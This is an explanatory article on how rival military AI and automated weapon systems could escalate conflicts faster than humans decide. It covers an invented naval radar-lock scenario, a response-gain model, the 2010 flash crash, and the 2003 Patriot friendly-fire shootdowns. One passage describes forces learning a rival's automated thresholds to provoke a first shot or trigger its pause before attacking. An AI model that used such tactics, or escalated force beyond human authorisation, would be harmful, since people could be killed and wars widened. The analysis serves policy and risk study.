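# Machine-speed escalation between military AI systems, secret near misses and uncertain attribution

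## What are coupled military AI systems, and what counts as escalation?

Machine-speed escalation is a rise in the intensity of a conflict through automated actions and replies that happen faster than people can make decisions. It becomes possible when rival armed forces field coupled systems. These are sensors, software and weapons on two or more sides whose outputs become each other's inputs, whether or not anybody designed them to interact. Some writers call a conflict that starts or widens this way a flash war, after the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within the hour while trading programs reacted to one another. Research on the subject draws on the study of weapons, older work about crises and the sociology of industrial accidents, but has few cases to study. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, concedes that with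 so little history, anyone who looks ahead risks mistaking projections for data.

An invented example helps to introduce most of the terms. A northern and a southern navy claim the same stretch of sea, and each sends out a patrol of small, armed, uncrewed boats. Each navy has given its boats a rule for responding to a radar lock, and neither knows the other's rule. A lock occurs when a fire-control radar stops sweeping and holds its beam on a single object. A warship does this shortly before it fires, but may also do it just to frighten someone. The northern boats lock back and hold the lock for as long as the other side does. The southern boats do the same, but also fire a warning burst after twenty seconds.

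One morning a northern boat's radar locks onto a southern boat, perhaps because of a fault that would have cleared in two seconds. The southern boat locks its radar onto the northern boat in return. The northern boat responds by holding its own lock, which now continues even if the original fault has cleared. Twenty seconds later the southern boat fires, and officers on both coasts start reading their screens.

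Coupled military AI systems don't need exotic technology. The Pentagon's Whiplash project is to build autonomous armed jet skis, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). On 30 September 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command for autonomous and robotic forces, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

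### From detection to engagement

Military writers call the steps from first contact to shot the kill chain. It starts with detection, when a receiver on the southern boat registers a steady radar beam. Identification is the judgement that the beam comes from a fire-control radar, that the radar is on a northern patrol boat and not a coastguard cutter, and that it is pointed at the southern boat. Decision means choosing which object to treat as a target and whether to use force against it now. Engagement is aiming, firing and, with a missile, steering it to the target. An error at one stage carries into the later ones, so a boat that has mistaken a trawler's navigation radar for a fire-control radar may aim and time its shot correctly but at the wrong target.

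Software can perform all of these steps. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, lists acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking the selected targets, timing the shot and guiding the munition in the last part of its flight. A weapon that does all of this still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chooses the individual target or the specific group of targets. It is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after activation. The distinction therefore depends on the decision step, and it is less clear than it looks. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive leaves open whether the brigade's original choice still covers each lone tank that the swarm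 then finds.

"AI" covers several kinds of software here, and they go wrong in different ways.

Fixed-rule automation follows rules its programmers wrote, such as "if another system locks on, lock back." An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence website, calls such systems "automated" and reserves "autonomous" for those that adapt and choose targets independently. A fixed rule is easy to predict in isolation. Problems arise in situations its programmers did not foresee, and the encounter at sea shows that two very simple rules are enough to create such a situation.

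Engineers train a machine-learned recognition program on thousands of radar traces or images until it can sort new ones, giving each a label and a degree of confidence. No one writes the sorting rule by hand, and often no one can read it afterwards. Sacks (2023) argues in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* that such a system can be trusted only within the range of data and scenarios used to test it, and that real combat often falls outside that range.

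A decision-support system recommends targets or courses of action to a person who formally decides, and does not fire weapons itself. In the encounter, it would run ashore, combining reports from the patrol and giving the duty officer a ranked list of possible responses. The Pentagon's directive applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover much of this software, however strongly the software influences what the officer does.

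The newest of these systems are language-model agents. Each is a model trained on large amounts of text and given access to other programs, so that it can break a goal into steps and carry them out. The American company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for a way of fighting in which such agents would plan, test and execute chains of actions alongside human staff. According to Just Security, it is unclear where agentic warfare falls in the Pentagon's categories.

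The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a report published in October 2026. The projects included target identification, surveillance processing and help with tactical decisions. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so this is weak evidence about the rest.

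### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control, which Leys sets out, come from Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, so the southern boat would report the lock and wait. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, so the duty officer would have those twenty seconds to press a button. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the boat is under way, either because its makers provided no way to do so or because the radio link is lost. The Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" roughly matches "in the loop", and its "operator-supervised autonomous" roughly matches "on the loop". Its plain "autonomous" covers both "on the loop" and "out of the loop", which causes much confusion.

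An American version of the southern patrol would probably face lighter scrutiny than most autonomous weapons, which need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense waives that review for operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vessels against equipment rather than people. These weapons must still follow the ordinary acquisition rules and allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has deliberately left that phrase vague, reasoning that the right level varies with circumstances.

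The level of human control is often a setting rather than a property of the machine. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which is control in the loop. The same hardware could run either way. For this reason the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called such labels "counter-productive" and preferred to ask which tasks fall to the person and which to the computer at each point in a mission. That criticism is fair, but the crude labels are still useful for studying escalation because they show whether a human decision comes between a rival's act and the response to it.

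Governments have not yet agreed on definitions. A 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. In November the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

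### What counts as escalation

The RAND Corporation's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Intensity covers weapons and targets ("vertical" escalation), and scope covers geography and the number of parties ("horizontal" escalation). More shooting counts as escalation only if a participant believes the conflict has changed in kind. The southern boat can therefore escalate the encounter by locking back, before it fires, if either navy considers that step significant. The northern navy may see routine signalling where the southern navy sees the last step before an attack, and under this definition each is right from its own point of view.

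Richard Smoke, a Cold War theorist on whom The Forge relies, held that the thresholds that matter are objective limits that both sides recognise and respect. RAND's analysts instead place thresholds in the minds of the participants, and add that leaders frequently do not know how they would react to an event until it happens. An automated system needs its threshold set beforehand, so someone has to type in the number twenty for the southern navy in peacetime. That person, perhaps a software contractor, settles a question that the cabinet may never have discussed. The resulting threshold is objective, but the other side cannot see it.

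RAND's analysts distinguish three ways in which a conflict can cross a threshold.

In deliberate escalation, a side takes a step that it knows is serious. For example, Germany waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to try to break a stalemate, but the campaign helped bring the United States into the war against it.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side takes an action deliberately, but its rival sees the action as more serious than intended. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target for purely practical reasons. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

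Accidental escalation starts with an action that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies. Threats can deter a deliberate step but not an inadvertent one, because the side taking it does not realise it has a choice. The remedy for inadvertent escalation is to make thresholds known. Accidents call for reliable equipment, training and firm rules for front-line forces. *Dangerous Thresholds* also warns that these remedies can conflict, as when forces postured to deter an enemy become more accident-prone.

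Automated exchanges fit the scheme badly. If a fault caused the first lock, the encounter began by accident, but the replies were not accidents, because each boat did exactly what its navy had set it to do. No officer chose to fire at that moment over that incident, either. It seems most accurate to call the trigger accidental and the replies inadvertent, though a real investigation would struggle to separate them.

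Publishing fixed rules might make encounters between the two navies more stable. Sacks considers a blockade by autonomous weapons that engage any foreign craft inside a set distance. He finds it most stable when the weapons behave reliably and the approaching side knows that they will, because everyone can then see the red line. But secrecy also has advantages. A northern captain who knew about the twenty seconds could repeatedly hold a lock for nineteen, and Leys observes that a perfectly predictable weapon is easy for a more adaptable opponent to beat.

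### Coupling without a shared network

The two patrols are connected only through what their sensors detect, with no shared cable, data link or software. The northern boat's radar beam is an action by one side and a sensor reading for the other. Any action that another force's machines can detect can create this connection, including a course change, a burst of jamming or a drone crossing a line. Most discussion of unreliable weapons concerns a single machine that errs and a human enemy who misreads it. Leys describes a less obvious case in which the interaction itself produces the miscalculation, so a commander cannot be certain under what conditions his own side's weapons would fire first. How large such an exchange grows depends on whether each response is stronger than the action that prompted it.

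Testing offers limited help. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, but the northern navy can't run its software against the southern navy's because each keeps its code secret. Experience also doesn't accumulate as it would with a machine that stayed the same. Leys argues that each new generation of weapons makes lessons from the last one less reliable.

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account of why such arrangements fail. The book grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow identified two conditions. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in sequences that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or understand at the time. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so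 trouble spreads before anyone can isolate it. When a system has both, small failures that would be harmless alone can combine into what he called a system accident. He called such accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

Coupling, in Perrow's sense, is a matter of degree and depends on how much time there is to respond. Two rivals' forces are coupled if each senses and responds to the other, but only loosely if an admiral takes an hour to decide each response. The coupling becomes tight if the systems respond without the admiral.

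Perrow's theory concerned installations under one management, so applying it to two hostile navies extends it. The navies are worse off in having no shared control room from which anybody could see both rules or shut down both patrols, but either navy can break the loop alone by dropping its lock. Perrow's critics studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and concluded that training, redundancy and open reporting can keep complex, fast-moving operations safe for long periods. The Cold War nuclear record supports both sides. *Dangerous Thresholds* cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who documented a series of accidents with American nuclear forces. None of them got out of control, but they happened despite enormous efforts to prevent them.

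A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm or war but did not. Attribution means establishing which system acted, who controlled it and whether anyone intended the act.

The worry about machine-speed escalation rests on three claims. The first is that speed leaves no time to correct errors. A two-second fault led to gunfire before anyone ashore understood it, though the claim fails if supervisors can in practice intervene or if designers build in a pause. The second is that secrecy prevents armed forces from learning from errors. Had the lock broken off at nineteen seconds, each navy would hold half the record and have a reason to classify it, although armed forces may well learn privately from incidents they never publish. The third is that doubt about who acted leads to a worse response. The northern government has to answer a burst of fire without knowing whether an officer,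 a line of code or an intruder in the southern network caused it. That doubt could push a government into hitting the wrong party or hitting too hard, but it could also give a frightened cabinet a reason to wait.

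## How can two automated systems escalate before anyone decides to?

Suppose a boat in the northern patrol turns up its radio transmitter to reach the shore in bad weather, and the signal spills into a band that a southern boat uses for navigation. The southern boat's receiver picks up strong noise. Its software has to classify the noise as weather, a badly tuned radio, or jamming, which means deliberately drowning out another force's signals.

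The southern navy's engineers had to choose how much evidence the software needs before it labels noise as jamming. They had good reason to set a low threshold, because they could lose the boat if the software missed a real attack, whereas a false alarm in a trial does almost no harm. The software applies the label and carries out the reply that the navy has approved for that category, which is to jam back. The northern boat's receiver now picks up the southern jamming. Its software does not link the jamming to the earlier transmission, which it logged as a routine call to shore, so it labels the jamming as unprovoked and jams in return.

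Only the first signal is ambiguous. By the second step the southern boat really is jamming, and by the third the northern boat is too. A better recognition program would not end the exchange, because it would identify each hostile signal more reliably and support a more confident reply. Afterwards, officers on each coast could check their own boat's log and find that the boat had responded to a hostile act as instructed.

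*Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, compares such exchanges to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. The writers expect engineers to build military software to win, and such software may rank escalation as the best immediate move on both sides. That seems right for software that plans ahead, but the boats in the radio incident only followed fixed rules.

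### When an incident grows and when it dies out

A simple model with invented numbers shows when the jamming fades and when it builds. Suppose each side answers an act of size x with one of size k times x, where size here means the power of a jamming burst in watts. The northern boats have a k of 1.5, so they answer each burst with one that has 50% more power. The southern boats have a k of 0.6, so they answer with 40% less.

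If the northern system sends a 10-watt burst, the southern system replies with 6 watts and the northern system then replies with 9. The round gain is the factor by which the incident changes after each side has replied. It is the product of the northern and southern k values, 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Each further round multiplies the incident by 0.9 again, so after thirty rounds it is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, of its original size, which is less than half a watt.

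Then the southern navy installs a software update, perhaps because captains complained that the boats gave way too easily, and the southern k rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The round gain is now 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If a round takes two seconds, thirty rounds pass in the minute a duty officer spends reviewing the first alert. In that minute, the bursts grow from 10 watts to roughly 2,400, a factor of 1.2³⁰, or about 237.

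| Round gain | Size after 20 seconds (10 rounds) | After 40 seconds (20 rounds) | After 60 seconds (30 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 times the original | 0.12 times | 0.04 times |
| 1.2 | 6.2 times | 38 times | 237 times |

Speed increases the number of rounds that fit into the time a person needs to understand the first one, but it does not change the gain. If officers on both coasts took half an hour over each round, a gain of 1.2 would still produce a 237-fold increase, but it would take fifteen hours, and somebody would presumably telephone the other side before then. With the automated systems, cutting the officer's review to thirty seconds would reduce the growth from 237-fold to about 15-fold.

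If both sides follow strict tit-for-tat, the round gain is exactly 1. A mistake then never fades, because each side keeps matching the other's response in full.

Real multipliers would also vary from one reply to the next. Suppose the southern navy never installs the update, and its boats respond with a multiplier of 0.6 when they read a northern act correctly but 1.8 when they mistake it for the start of an attack. If they make that mistake one time in six, their average multiplier is 0.8, the same as after the update. With five mistakes in thirty rounds, the typical number, the incident grows about tenfold. With ten, it grows about 2,500-fold. In roughly one encounter in ten, there are so few mistakes that the incident shrinks. Most of the average growth comes from a minority of encounters with unusually many mistakes.

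The ancestor of this model is a pair of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who studied the causes of war after serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. He wanted to describe arms races. With x and y as the armaments of two countries, his equations have this form:

dx/dt = ry − ax + g

dy/dt = sx − by + h

Here r and s measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how much cost and fatigue slow each country's buildup, and g and h stand for grievances that persist whatever the other side does. The race levels off if r × s is smaller than a × b and grows without limit if it is larger. As with the two patrols, whether one country's reaction is dangerous depends on the other's. Researchers still use models of this general kind. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas,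 2024), for example, simulates a race between a hypothetical dominant power and a rising one.

In Richardson's model, countries slow down because taxpayers tire of paying, which takes years. That can't happen within a minute, so only physical limits can slow a machine-speed exchange. If the northern boat's jammer can put out at most 500 watts, it reaches that limit after about 22 rounds, or 44 seconds. Guns run out of ammunition. A missile that needs three minutes to reach its target is too slow for two-second rounds, and a weapon with a range of five kilometres can't hit the other boat once it is six kilometres away. The figure of 237 is therefore not a forecast of destruction.

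These limits apply to the boats already there. If the navies have also programmed them to call in neighbouring patrols, the limits rise with each arrival. The model also leaves out rules that change the type of response, such as one that switches from jamming to gunfire above a certain power. A government is more likely to notice that switch than any increase in jamming power.

### Testing half of a pair

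In the southern navy's own trials, the update would look cautious. At 0.8, the boats still answer every act with a weaker one, so an examiner checking for overreaction would pass them. The northern navy knows that its boats answer with a stronger one, and may want them to, on the theory that a firm reply deters. Each navy can measure its own k precisely, but stability depends on the product of the two values, and neither navy knows the other's.

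The northern navy could try to estimate the southern k by watching how southern boats behave, but the estimate would go out of date with the next software update, and a careful rival would keep its wartime settings switched off in peacetime. Provoking the boats and measuring their response would give better data but would also start the kind of incident the navy wants to avoid. Sacks, writing for NDU Press, the Pentagon's university press, warned that the United States and China lack a clear framework for judging how their autonomous weapons would interact.

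It is hard to establish how even one of the two systems will respond if it has learned its behaviour from data. Armed forces have always had to validate their weapons in peacetime, but *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that this is harder for modern AI than for conventional equipment. A learned program may have no single k. It may respond to one jamming signal with a k of 0.6 and to a nearly identical one with a k of 2.

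Researchers have begun to treat this as part of a wider problem with how AI agents interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes military escalation among its case studies, though its evidence comes from simulations in which language models ran imaginary countries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contains a similar warning about feedback loops between autonomous weapons, and illustrates it with the 2010 stock market flash crash, an example that writers on the subject often use.

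### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed that afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the markets. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini trades electronically in Chicago, and its value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

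The company had set the program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took twenty minutes. An earlier sale of as many contracts had taken the company more than five hours, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that did take account of price and time.

High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms trade by computer within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000 in all. This raised the volume, and the mutual fund's program sold faster because it set its pace by volume. The program in effect treated heavy trading as a sign of plenty of willing buyers, which the regulators stressed is unreliable in a volatile market.

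Real buyers were scarce, and the fast traders began passing contracts among themselves. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Outstanding offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price dropped a further 1.7% in fifteen seconds.

At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, traced the stop to a fall of 12.75 index points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the exchange had built the safeguard to catch chains of automatic orders that would move the price by more than six points. During the five seconds traders could enter, change or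 cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. It then reopened the market with an auction. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover.

The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. According to the CFTC and SEC, it had sold some 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it sold more than half of its total afterwards, while prices were rising quickly. The order had helped to bring the market down but did far less harm after the pause, which suggests that the interaction between the programs mattered more than the size of the order.

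In the market for individual shares, many firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could find out why. Some staff suspected faulty data, and others feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. Many firms then offered worse prices or withdrew. There were no genuine offers to match some customers' orders, and shares traded for a cent or for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about three o'clock. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

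The order and the fast traders are only part of the explanation. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with misleading other traders by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He had changed or replaced such orders 19,000 times before cancelling them, and the CFTC held him significantly responsible for the imbalance in the market.

### How far the comparison with war holds

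The crash shows that automated systems can produce a violent result together without any of them malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account's trades in the E-mini for 6 May and the three days before it. They found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change when prices collapsed. In a 2014 version of the study, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately. The two patrol boats' logs would likewise show each system behaving roughly as it did every day.

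Separate firms had written the programs without knowing one another's rules, and the programs interacted only through the price and volume on the exchange, much as the patrols interact only through their sensors. In a summary for the London School of Economics, the same researchers point to another such event, a "flash rally" in US government bonds in October 2014.

The largest difference is that the E-mini traded on a single exchange, which could halt all trading in it at once without anyone's permission. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack such fail-safes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper agrees that nobody in a war occupies the exchange's position, but it proposes a circuit breaker based on a treaty.

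During the crash, firms also paused trading separately, which probably made things worse by removing buyers. A separate pause may work better in war, because a patrol that stops replying brings the round gain to zero. But the patrol may be hit as a result, and its commanders may fear that more than they fear the loop.

The authorities could also cancel the worst trades, so investors who had sold a share for a cent had it back that evening. No authority can undo the sinking of a ship. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws the same contrast between a market that recovered quickly and a war that might not. Regulators could study the event afterwards with full access to both sides' records, and their report still took nearly five months. Two navies would each have only half the record and would have to decide on a response in far less time.

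Any safeguard borrowed from finance has to withstand deliberate exploitation. Traders do deceive one another, as the charges against Sarao show, but they do it against the rules and with money at stake. Armed forces routinely hide their positions, imitate civilian signals and feed false readings to enemy sensors. A force that learned its rival's thresholds could provoke a first shot on purpose and then present itself as the victim, or set off the rival's automatic pause just before attacking.

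The comparison with stock markets is good evidence that automated systems can escalate in response to one another when each works as designed, even in a market that regulators watched far more closely than anyone watches a disputed sea. It is a poor guide to how often military systems would do the same, because stock markets link thousands of participants who trade all day, while rival patrols seldom meet and their governments can usually order them to keep their distance.

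### Which step limits the speed?

Faster decisions make an exchange much shorter only when deciding takes up much of the time. A side's reply time is the time it needs to decide plus the time its action needs to take effect, and automation removes most of the decision time. In a hypothetical case where the decision takes sixty seconds and the action takes ten, a machine replies up to seven times as fast as a person. If the decision takes five minutes and the action takes thirty, removing the decision altogether shortens the reply by only a seventh. A sceptic can reasonably say that much of war is like the second case, because ships, troops and shells take time to travel however quickly the order is given.

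Cyber operations come closest to the first case. Blocking an address or cutting off part of a network takes effect almost at once. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez that logistics hold back physical warfare but cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed.

Breaking into a well-defended network used to be slow because people had to search for flaws by hand, but that search is getting faster too. *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare* (Wilson and Donnelly, 2026) describes a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which programs had to find and repair unknown flaws within seconds or minutes, a job that takes human teams weeks or months. The paper treats fully autonomous cyber war between AI systems as expected but not yet real, though it lists automated intrusion detection, automatic quarantine and self-adapting malware among the parts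 already in use. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that if AI improves attack without improving defence to match, cyber conflict could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. A cyber exchange would not end because one side ran out of ammunition, but many of its early rounds would be easier to reverse than gunfire, because engineers can restore a disconnected network.

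In short-range drone combat, flights last seconds or minutes, so an operator's thinking time takes up a large share of each exchange. Automation would speed up the fighting considerably, but most of it has yet to happen. Scharre described the drones in Ukraine as mostly remote-controlled and barely cooperating with one another, and he expects warfare by large autonomous swarms to take decades to develop. The first shot between two patrols at peace crosses an escalation threshold, but faster drone combat between armies already at war may change who wins a trench without crossing one.

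Missile defence is the clearest case of a decision that people cannot make in time. Scharre noted that countries have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles, rockets and artillery since at least the 1980s, because the threats arrive too fast for a crew to handle one by one. But this speed adds little to an escalation loop. Destroying a missile gives the attacker's systems hardly anything new to respond to, so the defender's k is close to zero. The exception is an interceptor that hits an aircraft by mistake, since the victim's government will treat that as an attack.

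The sceptic's point is strongest for intercontinental missiles. They take roughly half an hour to reach another continent, as they did in the 1960s, and software cannot shorten the flight. Leaders under such an attack must decide before the warheads land whether to fire missiles that they might otherwise lose. Automation could give them more time to decide or less. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, suggest that autonomous systems might in some cases give leaders more time and make nuclear escalation less likely. They also warn that machines could speed up the conventional fighting beforehand, and that a government afraid of losing quickly might turn to nuclear weapons sooner. The danger would then come from the fast weapons used in the first hours of fighting.

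How far governments will automate the nuclear decision itself depends on more than competition in speed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* links the choice to each state's confidence in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The more confident a government is that enough of its weapons would survive, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI to fire them in time.

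## How fast and autonomous are the weapons in use, and what has gone wrong with them?

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that can choose a target and fire without a person approving each shot. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists the Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system on warships, the Patriot missile system on land, and Harpy-type drones, which circle over an area until they find a radar, then dive into it.

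Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Crews can set it to find and shoot them automatically because, as Leys explains, the ship could be lost while the gun waited for approval. A missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second would come over the radar horizon about 28 kilometres away, giving the ship some ninety seconds' warning. The gun can hit it only in roughly the last 1.5 kilometres, which the missile crosses in five seconds. A sailor can decide beforehand whether to switch on the automatic mode, but would hardly have time to judge each target.

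Other weapons give people plenty of time to decide before launch but none afterwards. The American Mk-60 CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule, waits underwater until it detects the sonar signature of an enemy ship. The risk is that the political situation has changed since the crew decided to lay it.

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. Both armies therefore use software that, once the operator has chosen a target, tracks it through the last stage of the attack. Until recently this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in drones, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

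| Weapon | What the machine does | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Detects, tracks and fires at missiles | Switching the mode on; a few seconds to stop it |
| Patriot | Classifies objects and manages the launch | Approving or stopping the launch; about a minute in one 2003 case |
| Harpy | Searches an area and dives on a radar | Choosing the area before launch |
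| Drone with last-stage guidance | Holds and follows a chosen target | Choosing the target while the link lasts |
| Russian Molniya with an AI module, as Ukrainian investigators describe it | Flies to a site and selects an object there | Choosing the site before launch |

The trouble with automatic missile defences starts when their software labels an aircraft as a missile, as Patriot's did twice in 2003.

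### The Patriot incidents of 2003

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a truck where soldiers watch the radar screens. The radar detects and identifies objects, and a computer station manages the launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Raytheon, the manufacturer, describes the operation as automated, with a human override.

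During the invasion of Iraq, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general task of shooting down aircraft, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's beam. They engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none did any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005) called this a substantial success in a report that also examined three cases of friendly fire.

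Late on 22 March, Greenwich time, a British Tornado bomber began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for its battery. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

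The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the mistake got through each stage of the kill chain. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending bomber fit them. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, given what Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could still have recognised the aircraft through an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes.

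The crew also lacked a wider view of the airspace. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was cut off, not that the machine was acting by itself.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. As the humans in the loop, they could have prevented the shot, but almost everything in their training and on their screen gave them reason to fire.

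US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry accepted that the crew had followed its rules but listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery, its procedures or the rules.

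The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of how US Patriot missiles shot down a Navy F/A-18 fighter on 2 April 2003. Two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq when operators at one Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile. They told their command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, operators at a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for them. Each report made the operators at all three posts more confident that the track was a missile. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for something much faster.

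Three matching reports looked like strong confirmation, but they were much weaker evidence if the posts shared a fault or influenced one another. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, gives a fuller account for a Dallas television station. He had travelled with the unit but left before the shooting, so his account relies on unnamed Army sources. They told him that an officer ordered the battery to ready its launchers, which set off an automatic sequence. The operators could have called up data showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone checked.

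About a hundred miles to the south, the same sources said, another battery's screen changed its label for the other F/A-18 from an aircraft to a missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers were further from the front and had more time, so they waited to examine the flight data. The second aircraft survived. If the account is right, the two crews faced much the same error on the same night, and the second crew avoided shooting down an aircraft because it had more time.

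The next day the first crew's screen showed fifteen missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and held their fire. Their distrust saved aircraft that day, but people could have died if one of the missiles had been real.

### Why a rare error caused so many wrong shots

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the thirty days of the campaign. Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 flights. The error rate per launch was much higher. Breaking Defense puts the number of Patriot launches at eleven, so nearly one in five hit an allied aircraft.

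The Board thought the system's largely automatic procedure would suit a heavy missile attack, when most contacts on the screen are hostile. Over Iraq, however, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. On a peacetime patrol, an even higher proportion of contacts are harmless. Suppose a patrol meets 10,000 harmless vessels for every real attacker, and its software wrongly labels one harmless vessel in a thousand as hostile. The software will raise ten false alarms for each real attack, so a crew that trusts its alarms will be wrong ten times out of eleven.

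### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar

On 24 March an American F-16 was flying about thirty miles south of Najaf when a Patriot radar locked onto it. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the pilot received an alert that a radar had targeted him, assumed that it was Iraqi and fired. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* carries Central Command's statement that the aircraft's anti-radiation missile damaged the radar but caused no American casualties.

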